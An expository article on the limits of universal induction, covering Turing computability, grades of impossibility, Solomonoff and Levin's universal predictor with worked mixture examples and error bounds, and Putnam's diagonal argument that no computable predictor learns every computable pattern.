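# Whether a Universal Learner Is Possible: Computability, Complexity and Physical Limits on Induction

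## The question and the kinds of limit

A universal learner is a hypothetical system that could learn anything learnable, whatever the source of the data. The idea grows out of the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The prevailing view among Bayesian philosophers, and a standard lesson in machine learning, is that no such system exists, because every learning method relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) contrasts this view with the one approach that promises a universal learner, a predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

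In its simplest form, the question is about a learner who sees 0s and 1s arrive one at a time and, before each symbol, gives a probability that it will be a 1. A predictor is a fixed rule that takes any finite string of past symbols and returns a probability for the next. On 010101..., a sensible predictor will soon put nearly all its probability on the right symbol. The question is whether one predictor could do as well on every sequence that has a pattern. Text, pictures and measurements can all be coded as strings of 0s and 1s, and Sterkenburg suggests that this set-up has some claim to cover learning problems of every kind.

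The answer depends on what counts as a pattern. The sequence 0100011011000... lists all binary words in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, .... A few lines of code generate it, but *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) points out that it looks as complex as any sequence can to a device with a fixed, finite memory. Under the most generous precise definition, a sequence has a pattern if some program, however long or slow, produces it. Making this exact requires a definition of a program.

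### Machines, programs and halting

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined a machine with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, now called a Turing machine. At each step, the machine scans one square. A finite table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the scanned symbol. Turing's first example has four states and prints 010101... forever.

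Since the table is finite, one can write it as a whole number. Turing did this for his first machine and got a number of 47 digits. Every program therefore has a place in a single numbered list. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine on its tape and prints what that machine would print. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite tape.

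Something is computable if a Turing machine that always halts with an answer can produce it. A sequence is computable if a single machine, given any n, halts with the nth symbol. A computable source is a process whose probabilities a machine can calculate to any accuracy, such as a coin that lands heads one time in three. A computable sequence is the special case without chance. There are more infinite sequences than whole numbers, and therefore more than programs, so most sequences are uncomputable.

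A function is total if it has a value for every input, and partial if the program that computes it may run forever on some inputs. Most of the impossibility proofs depend on this difference. Suppose a machine could list all the total computable functions and nothing else, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is total and computable, so it should be in the list, but it differs from each fₙ at input n. So no machine can produce such a list. With partial functions the contradiction disappears, because fₙ(n) may have no value, and then neither does g(n). A machine can list all programs, but no machine can remove exactly those that run forever on some input.

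A similar argument shows that no machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a machine could. Then we could write a program that takes a number n, finds out whether the nth program halts on input n, returns that program's answer plus 1 if it does, and returns 0 if it does not. This new program always answers. It has a number of its own, say m, and on input m it would have to return its own answer plus 1, which is impossible. People usually credit the problem to Turing, but the logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s. Turing proved a related result in 1936, that no general process can tell which machines go on printing digits forever.

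### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

These results concern Turing machines, but they matter more widely because of the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever can be computed by what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it yields the result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Nobody has proved the thesis, since "insight" is not a mathematical term, but very different attempts to define calculation by rule all led to the same set of functions.

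The mathematical Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can compute by following instructions. It leaves open whether some physical object that follows no instructions might behave in a way that no Turing machine could reproduce. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes the two because the original arguments support only the mathematical one. He defends a modest version of the physical thesis, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* treats the strong versions, on which a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, as open.

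An imaginary device called an accelerating Turing machine shows the difference between the two theses. It does its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two moments. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a chosen square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer. The machine involves no logical contradiction, so if it cannot exist, the reason is physical.

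### Three readings of "learns anything learnable"

One may want a universal learner to be reliable, meaning that it succeeds on every source in a stated class. If that class is all computable sources, the learner's probabilities must converge to the true ones with probability 1, and a rule that does this is a universal predictor. Calling it "universal" assumes that the world contains only computable sources, which is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis. Sterkenburg finds this assumption hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

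Optimality instead restricts the methods the learner is compared with. An optimal learner does nearly as well as any method in a stated class, whatever the data. If the class contains every computable predictor, we need only the original thesis about calculation by rule, because those predictors are methods that somebody could write down and follow. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can guarantee that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

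The value of an optimality result depends on the class of predictors it covers. No computable predictor can match every computable predictor on every sequence, but Leshem showed that one can match all the primitive-recursive predictors. On every sequence, its expected number of wrong guesses exceeds that of any one of them by an amount that becomes negligible as a share of the symbols seen. Primitive-recursive programs are, roughly, those in which every loop has a limit on its repetitions that the program works out before the loop begins. They always halt, and a machine can list them, so Leshem's predictor can run more and more of them side by side and give greater weight to those that have done well. The class is wide and includes a well-known family of methods from data compression. Leshem also proved that no primitive-recursive predictor can match the whole class, so his own predictor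 must fall outside it.

A third reading requires a learner to pick up any task that a human can. This is probably what most people mean by general intelligence, and it is the hardest of the three to state exactly. It neither follows from the other two nor implies them. A person meets it by definition, yet could study the output of a simple random-number program for years without learning to predict it, even though another short program could do so without error. Reliability does not require learning by any deadline, so a reliable predictor may need more data to learn a language than any child hears.

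Even reliability and optimality, which sound like near neighbours, can come apart. Let the nth symbol of a sequence be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not, and write every symbol twice, so that 011 would become 001111. No machine can produce this doubled sequence, but a trivial rule does tolerably well on it: expect every second symbol to repeat the one before, and half the guesses at least will be right. Now take any predictor that is reliable on all computable sources and give it one quirk. As long as the data agree with the doubled sequence, it predicts the opposite of the symbol that comes next. No computable source gives a positive probability to a single uncomputable sequence, so the data from such a source will, with probability 1, depart from the doubled sequence at some point, and after that the quirk never operates again. The altered predictor is therefore still reliable.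 On the doubled sequence itself it is wrong every time, and a rule that a child could follow beats it. (No machine could run the altered predictor, but reliability as defined does not require that one could.)

### Grades of limit

"Impossible" covers several different situations, and they differ in what it would take to escape them.

At the top are questions that no Turing machine can answer, however much time and memory it has, even by successive guesses. Suppose the owner of a web server with unlimited memory wants to know whether it will go on answering requests forever. Testing it on a million requests would not settle the question, because a server that seems to have stalled may only be slow, and one that is answering may stall tomorrow. This is in essence the question that Turing proved unanswerable in 1936. A construction in Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of Solomonoff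 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, implies something stronger: no Turing machine can make guesses about all such programs that eventually settle on the truth. The owner would need a different kind of machine, and logic does not rule one out. Ord and Kieu (2003) observe in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the argument behind the halting problem yields a contradiction only when a type of machine computes its own diagonal function, the g of the argument above. A stronger type could answer the question for Turing machines, but it would face a halting problem of its own, and whether anyone could build one depends on physics.

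Other questions are uncomputable but reachable in the limit. A user wondering whether a frozen program will ever finish can guess "no", keep watching, and switch to "yes" if it does. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is still "no", the user cannot tell whether it is final. A quantity f(x) is limit computable if some machine produces a series of guesses φ(x, 1), φ(x, 2), φ(x, 3), … that converges to f(x). It is semicomputable if, in addition, the guesses never go down, so that each is at least as good as the one before. Whether the frozen program will finish is semicomputable, with "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Whether exactly one of two frozen programs will finish is only limit computable, since the guess may rise to "yes" when one stops and fall back to "no" when the other does.

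Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable quantity to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any time to get its current answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable in this sense. Overcoming the limit would require a signal that the guess has settled, or a way to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, as the accelerating machine does. A cut-off rule does not supply that signal. Sterkenburg argues that if a machine can follow the rule, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which is no longer universal.

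Other problems can certainly be solved by a machine, but the time required grows extremely fast with their size. Suppose someone has 100 possible guests and a long list of conditions ("if Ann and Bob come, then Carol or Dan must come too"), and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. The truth-table method of elementary logic settles this by trying every combination. With 10 guests there are 1,024 combinations. With 100 there are more than 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Doubling the computer's speed would let it handle only one more guest in the same time.

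Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of them believe that the guest-list problem is intractable, but nobody has proved it. The case against fast universal learners also rests on an unproved conjecture, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Mathematicians could therefore lift this limit by discovering a fast algorithm. Physics could also lift it, if some device turned out to be fundamentally more efficient than a Turing machine. Quantum computers may be such devices for certain problems, and the encyclopedia's *The Church-Turing Thesis* reports a continuing debate about this. If neither happens, one can settle for a method that works on the guest lists people actually draw up.

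A problem can also be tractable and still require more matter or energy than there is. The work of adding two numbers by the school method grows only in proportion to the number of digits. But nobody could add two numbers of 10¹⁰⁰ digits each, because the observable universe holds only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to write them with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* makes the same point about computable functions in general. The definition gives the machine unlimited tape and time, so some functions count as computable even though a computer made from all the atoms in the universe could not hold the working. If a task really needs that much storage, better programming cannot make it feasible. That would require more matter and energy, or physical laws that let each atom store far more.

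The weakest kind of limit is cost. Sequencing the genome of every living person would require no new mathematics or physics, only more laboratories and money than anyone has yet offered. Engineering overcomes limits of this kind, sometimes quickly. In 1947 Turing expected the Automatic Computing Engine, which he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, to do the work of about 10,000 human clerks. A pilot version was running three years later.

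## The universal predictor of Solomonoff and Levin

The case for a universal learner rests on a definition that Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and that Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made rigorous around 1970. The universal predictor keeps every theory of the data, rather than choosing one, and gives each a weight that depends on how well it has predicted so far. Two of its supporters, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, write in a textbook quoted by Sterkenburg that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make the fullest case for it in terms a non-specialist can follow.

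### Mixing predictions

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s comes from one of three sources: a fair coin, a source that alternates 0101..., or a source that prints only 0s. Before seeing any data, we give these candidates the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (The weights may add up to less than 1, and the missing eighth leaves room for more candidates.) The mixture's value for a string is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the candidates give it:

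ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x)

Here wᵢ is the weight of candidate i, and μᵢ(x) is the probability that candidate i generates a sequence beginning with x. For the string 0, the sum is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 5/8. For 01, it is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 3/8. We predict the next symbol by dividing the sum for the longer string by the sum for the shorter one, so the probability of a 1 after a 0 is 3/8 divided by 5/8, or 60%.

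Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After each symbol, we multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it assigned to that symbol, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The results for ten alternating bits are as follows.

| Symbols seen | Coin | Alternating | All zeros | Probability of the correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
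| 01 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| 0101 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 0% | 94.4% |
| 0101010101 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 99.9% |

The first 1 rules out the all-zeros source. The coin remains possible because it can produce any string, but each further symbol halves its weight relative to the alternating source.

Log loss, the usual score for such predictions, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/4 gives two. Over the ten symbols, the coin's total loss is 10 bits, the alternating source's is zero, and the mixture's is about 1.80 bits. Even if the alternation goes on forever, the mixture's total will never exceed 1.81 bits.

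A two-line proof, which Sterkenburg sets out, shows why the extra loss stays so small. The mixture is a sum with no negative terms, and one of its terms is wᵢμᵢ(x), so

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x), and therefore −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ.

The first inequality is called dominance, which means that one probability assignment is never smaller than a fixed positive fraction of another. The second restates this in terms of log loss. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their log losses add, and a predictor's total log loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole string. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of candidate i by at most −log wᵢ. In the example, this bound is 1 bit for the coin, 2 for the alternating source and 3 for the all-zeros source.

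This excess is known as regret. The bound on it holds for every string, and the proof makes no assumption about where the string came from. The mixture can also include an unlikely candidate without adding much regret. If a source with a starting weight of one in a million turns out to be the right one, the mixture's total regret is at most 20 bits, however long the string.

### Every program a candidate

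A mixture of a few candidate sources can be extended to include every computable source. There are infinitely many of these, but each has a program and programs can be numbered, so every source can be given a positive share of the total weight. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of prediction, and according to Sterkenburg, one of them was exactly this mixture. It is a universal predictor because it is reliable on every computable source.

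The universal predictor is difficult to calculate. The obvious method, adding up the terms for all computable sources, fails because no machine can list those sources. A program describes a computable source only if it gives a probability for every string, and identifying the programs that do so is as impossible as identifying those that compute total functions.

Levin's solution was to admit the defective programs as well. His framework uses monotone Turing machines, which read an input tape in one direction only and write to an output tape without erasing, so the output can only grow. If a fair coin toss determines each input bit, the output is random, and the probability that it begins with x defines a source. A machine that copies its input gives the fair-coin source, and one that ignores its input and prints 0101... gives the alternating source. Every other computable source also has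 a machine that gives it.

Some monotone machines stop producing output partway. For example, a machine might read a bit and copy it to its output. If the bit is 0, it then prints 0s forever. If the bit is 1, it reads a second bit. If the second bit is 0, it prints 0s forever, and if it is 1, it keeps running but prints nothing more. The probability that the output begins with 1 is 1/2, with 10 is 1/4, and with 11 is 0. So after a 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 0. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that no next symbol ever comes.

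A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for such losses. The probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than that of x, whereas for an ordinary source they add up to exactly that. Some writers interpret the lost probability as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg thinks it is mainly a formal device, and points out that anyone who wanted to represent the end of the universe could code it into the sequence itself.

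A machine can list all monotone machines, just as it can list all programs. It can also approximate the value that each one's semimeasure assigns to a string x, by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer and adding to a total whenever an output begins with x. The total never goes down, so these semimeasures are semicomputable. A mixture of all of them, with suitable weights, is also semicomputable and therefore belongs to the same class. It dominates every member of that class, including all the computable sources.

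### The universal prior

The weights still need fixing. Solomonoff based his on the lengths of programs for a universal machine. Feed a universal monotone machine with coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where we count only the shortest part of each input that is enough to produce x. If a machine T has a description of 20 bits, then one time in about a million the coin tosses begin with that description, and the universal machine goes on to behave like T. M(x) is therefore at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that T gives to x, which is dominance again.

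Rathmanner and Hutter explain why short programs get more weight by treating all strings of some fixed length as equally likely programs. If the strings are 50 bits long, a program that needs only 10 bits leaves the other 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ of the strings contain it. A program of 30 bits leaves 20 free and appears in 2²⁰ strings, about a million times fewer. Treating the strings equally thus produces a preference for simple explanations. They see this as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data with Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

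The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal machine. *On Algorithmic Complexity, Universal Priors and Ockham's Razor* introduces it with three strings of twenty bits: twenty 1s, ten repetitions of 10, and the irregular 01101110010010110100. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, about one in a million, but only the third looks random. "Twenty ones" describes the first completely, while the third seems to need writing out in full. For longer strings, the difference is greater. A short program can print a million alternating bits, but most strings of a million bits have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

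This definition depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much that choice matters. Any program for machine A will run on machine B if we put a translator in front of it, a fixed program that makes B imitate A. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a string can be at most 1,000 bits more complex on B than on A. With a translator in the other direction as well, the two complexities of any string differ by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. The difference can be large relative to a string of twenty bits, but it hardly matters for one of a billion bits.

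*Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010) credits the theorem to Kolmogorov and to Solomonoff, who arrived at it independently and in slightly different terms. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff arrived at "Kolmogorov" complexity before Kolmogorov did, and needed it only as a step towards his prior.

A source μ also has a complexity, K(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The universal prior gives each source the weight 2^(−K(μ)). These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, because then no sequence of coin tosses can begin with two different programs. Mixing all semicomputable semimeasures with these weights gives the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, as feeding coin tosses to a universal machine. This agreement is not obvious, because the mixture averages over probabilistic sources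 while the machine runs only deterministic programs on random input. Advocates take it as a sign that the definition is natural.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the predictor differently, from four requirements on a forecaster's behavior. The forecaster must state each prediction as a program and choose consistently between bets. Its initial preferences may depend only on the stakes and the programs' lengths. And it must not abandon a program merely because a new observation agreed with it. All four requirements are needed to single out a method.

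The demand about length is the most open to question, because lengths depend on the code. Sunehag and Hutter themselves give the example of a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that separates fruit from vegetables first gives the carrot a probability of 1/2, and a code with one letter for each item gives it 1/3.

Researchers also disagree about how much the preference for simplicity contributes. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor converges on every computable source because it dominates all of them, which any positive weights would ensure. The choice of weights affects how soon it learns each source. On this view, the convergence theorem does not show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

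### How fast it learns

Solomonoff proved the central theorem in 1978. Suppose the data come from a computable source μ. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The theorem says that the expected total of these squares, over all time, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives the bound as −(1/2) ln C, where C is the constant of dominance. Substituting 2^(−K(μ)) for C yields the form above. Rathmanner and Hutter's figure is twice as large because they count the error on both symbols. An infinite series of squared errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

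The theorem follows from the regret bound and a standard inequality. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the predictor assigns it probability q, the inequality implies that the expected extra log loss at that step is at least (2 / ln 2)(p − q)² bits, or about 2.9 times the squared error. The regret bound limits the total extra log loss to K(μ) bits, so the squared errors total at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

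For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 35. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be expected to miss by that much or more at most about 3,500 times, even on an endless sequence. It can be expected to miss by 0.5 or more at most 138 times. If the source involves no chance, someone who always guesses the symbol the predictor favours loses at least one bit with each wrong guess, and so guesses wrongly at most 100 times. These are small numbers for a method that starts with no information about the source. However, the theorem does not limit when the errors occur, and some may come very late.

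The predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, but this lost probability does little harm to these results. Solomonoff's theorem concerns a normalised version of the predictor, which divides both probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. In 2008 he also showed that, on data from a source of complexity k, the expected total loss over all steps is at most k ln 2, or about 69 for the 100-bit source. Because this total is finite, the loss at each step approaches zero in the long run.

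Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose each decision brings a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what happens next, and compare someone who relies on the predictor with someone who knows the true source. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the difference between the square roots of their total expected losses. For a 100-bit source, this difference is at most about 11.8. If the person who knows the source has a total expected loss of 10,000, the other person's is at most about 12,500, or 25% more. If it is a million, the gap is at most 2.4%.

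The theorem does not require the future to resemble the past, an assumption that Hume found underlying all induction. If a source prints a million 0s and then switches to the binary digits of π, its program must include instructions for the switch. This makes the program somewhat longer, and the error bound rises accordingly. When the future does resemble the past, a sharper bound is available. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. At first, the bound on the total error is of the order of a million. Once the image has appeared in full, the predictor only has to learn that it repeats, and the bound on all future error becomes very small.

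The predictor can also learn general laws, which many earlier methods could not. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives the probability of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After a thousand black ravens and no others, the next raven has a 99.9% chance of being black. But the rule gives a probability of zero to all ravens in an endless series being black, however many black ravens have been seen, because it spreads its weight evenly over all proportions between 0 and 1 and leaves none for exactly 1. The universal prior gives this law substantial weight because, if 1 stands for a black raven, the very short program "print 1 forever" produces the whole series. As black ravens accumulate, the probability of the law approaches 1.

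After n black ravens, the probability that the next one is an exception is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which depends on how simple the number n is, so it does not fall smoothly as n grows. An exception is more probable after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because a program that prints 1,000,000 1s and then a 0 is shorter than one that prints 982,093 1s and then a 0. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that this looks strange, but think there is some sense in being cautious about round numbers. The probabilities are tiny in any case, and their sum over all n is finite.

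### If nature is not computable

The convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable source. Advocates answer doubts about this assumption with the regret bound, which assumes nothing about the source. It says that the universal predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the computable predictor's complexity in bits.

A coin's chance of landing heads may be an uncomputable number, as most numbers between 0 and 1 are. No program describes such a source exactly, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it. But Laplace's rule is easy to compute and learns any coin's chance of heads from the tosses. Its total extra loss, compared with knowing that chance, grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. If a 500-bit program computes Laplace's rule, the universal predictor loses at most 500 bits more than the rule does, however many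 tosses there are, so the difference per toss soon becomes negligible.

The same reasoning applies to the doubled halting sequence, on which a perverse but reliable predictor can be wrong every time. A predictor that uses the rule that every second symbol repeats the one before loses one bit per pair of symbols. The universal predictor loses at most the same amount plus the few bits needed to state the rule. It is therefore optimal as well as reliable, relative to the class of computable predictors.

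Sterkenburg notes that a mixture that is optimal in log loss may still fail to converge to the right symbols on a sequence where some candidate's predictions do. The candidate's probabilities for the right symbols may approach 1 so slowly that its total loss is infinite. The mixture can then keep making occasional bad predictions while its extra loss stays within a constant limit. For any two universal predictors of Solomonoff and Levin's type, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

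Solomonoff and Levin defined a universal predictor, and the theorems give guarantees about it, but neither the definition nor the theorems explain how to build one. Solomonoff called his solution to the problem of induction "theoretical" because any equally accurate device would have to be uncomputable. A machine can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that never decrease. But a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the estimates of both values rise, the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

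## Diagonal arguments that no machine can learn every computable pattern

No machine can implement the universal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's work on induction. Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a new form of inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. He wanted to define a degree of confirmation, a number that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that no such definition could capture what a good scientist does.

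### Two demands on an inductive method

Putnam imagined objects in a fixed order, each either red or not. If we write 1 for red and 0 for anything else, the degree of confirmation of "the next object is red" becomes the probability that a 1 follows a given string, which makes Carnap's problem the same as Solomonoff's.

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg restates in modern terms two demands that Putnam made of an inductive method. First, the method must detect every computable pattern. If some program generates the sequence, the probability that the method gives to the correct next symbol must eventually stay above 1/2. Putnam thought that scientists would sooner or later notice any such pattern, so a reconstruction of their reasoning should too. Second, the method must be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it.

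No method meets both demands. For any computable predictor, we can write a second program, the adversary, that runs the predictor on the symbols printed so far and then prints whichever symbol the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. If both symbols get exactly 1/2, it prints 0. The adversary can always compute its next symbol, so its output is a computable sequence. On that sequence the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first demand.

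(A machine that calculates probabilities only to a certain accuracy may be unable to tell 1/2 from a slightly larger number. In that case the adversary can print a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.51, and the predictor still does hardly better than a coin.)

Carnap did not accept the first demand. Putnam had given the example of a world in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate account of them had to allow for it. Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider" a law of this kind. He was prepared to require only that a method learn laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it. A machine can list all exact laws of finite span, and a computable predictor can learn every law on such a list. Carnap's restriction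 therefore removes the contradiction, but a method that learns only those laws is not a universal learner.

### The adversary against Laplace's rule

The adversary can easily defeat Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being a 1 when s of the first n symbols were 1s.

| Symbols so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | The adversary prints |
|---|---|---|
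| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The adversary produces the alternating sequence 010101... Laplace's rule never learns this pattern because it counts the 1s but ignores their order. Its log loss over the first ten symbols is about 11.4 bits, which is worse than the 10 bits from assigning each symbol a probability of 1/2.

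The obvious fix is to keep separate counts of the symbols that have followed a 0 and those that have followed a 1. The improved rule learns 0101... quickly, but its adversary prints 001 and then 0011 0011 0011..., which most people would recognise within about a dozen symbols. A rule that looks back two places can learn this sequence too, but it will have its own adversary. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes a radio lecture in which Putnam drew the general conclusion. For any learning machine, one can build another that learns everything the first one learns and also the pattern that defeated it, so "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

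As predictors improve, the patterns that defeat them can become harder to spot. The adversary is the predictor's own program plus a few lines to reverse its guesses, so the sequence it prints has a Kolmogorov complexity at most a constant number of bits above the predictor's. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. From this, the computer scientist Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Guessing at random does not help, because the adversary can estimate the probability of each guess and print the less likely symbol.

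Legg also showed that predictors of nearly this minimum size exist. Such a predictor has a number h built in, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. To predict a symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed a symbol at that position, then copies the symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. Once the data are longer than the output of any program that stops printing, only the h programs that print forever can reach that position, and the predictor soon settles on a correct one. For n = 100, the predictor needs about 114 bits plus a constant.

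The difficulty is finding h, which no machine can calculate for every n. With those values, a machine could list a set of sequences that included all the computable ones, and no machine can do that. The predictor has to be given this information at the start and cannot get it from the data. Legg adds that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such algorithms. Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition and covers every computable pattern, but computable predictors with comparable power are necessarily long and hard to analyse.

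### How the universal predictor escapes, and where it is caught

Putnam's argument implies that the universal predictor is uncomputable, since it does learn every computable sequence. Leike and Hutter give a direct proof. Suppose a machine could calculate the universal predictor's predictions, and the adversary's program is 1,000 bits long. The universal prior M includes this program, so the value it gives to the adversary's output can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But each symbol the adversary prints has a probability of at most 1/2 under M, so after 1,001 symbols the value is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹, which contradicts the lower bound.

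Levin's framework seemed to avoid the diagonal argument by replacing computable probabilities with semicomputable ones. An adversary can compute only rising estimates of these probabilities, so it cannot tell which symbol will end up with a probability of 1/2 or less, and the simple construction fails. The universal prior is semicomputable and dominates the rest of that class. If we counted anything semicomputable as a possible method, the universal predictor would apparently qualify and be as good as any other.

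Sterkenburg explains that this does not work because a learner needs the probability of the next symbol, which is a ratio of two values of the prior, and these ratios are not semicomputable.

Suppose a predictor learns every computable sequence, and we can compute estimates of its probabilities that never go down and converge to the true values. We start by printing 1s. Because the predictor learns the sequence 111..., after enough 1s it must give another 1 a probability above 1/2. We can find such a point by estimating its predictions after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on, all in parallel, until one estimate exceeds 1/2. The true probability then exceeds 1/2 too, since the estimates never go down. At that point we print a 0. We then print 1s until the predictor again gives a 1 more than 1/2, print another 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor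 favours the wrong symbol infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence.

This is essentially Putnam's original proof. His second demand was weaker than computability, since it required only a way to calculate how many confirming cases would bring the probability above 1/2. A predictor with semicomputable probabilities would satisfy it.

Leike and Hutter had already proved the same result in 2015 by a less direct route, using sequences in which every symbol appears twice in a row. On at least one of these, the probability that the universal predictor assigns to the second symbol of each pair repeating the first does not converge to 1. A rival predictor can copy the universal predictor's probabilities for the first symbol of each pair and assign probability 1 to the second repeating it. On this sequence, the universal predictor's log loss exceeds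 the rival's by an amount that grows without limit. If the universal predictor's probabilities were semicomputable, the rival's would be too, and the extra loss would have to stay below a constant.

Both proofs fail if the estimates can go down as well as up, because an estimate above 1/2 may later fall below it. The universal predictor's probabilities are still limit computable. Whether that is enough for a theory of learning is a separate dispute.

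A halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given Turing machine will halt, would not solve the problem either. A predictor with this oracle could calculate the universal predictor's probabilities to any accuracy, and so learn every computable source. But an adversary with the same oracle could generate a sequence that the predictor never learned, and that no Turing machine could produce without the oracle. A stronger oracle, which answered halting questions about machines equipped with the first, would make it possible to learn this sequence, but also to build a new adversary.

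As Sterkenburg notes, the same thing happens at every later stage. The oracle would be enough for someone who believes that nature contains only Turing-computable sources and wants to learn all of them, but it would not help someone who wants a predictor that matches every available method, because the oracle also makes new methods available.

### Degrees of uncomputability

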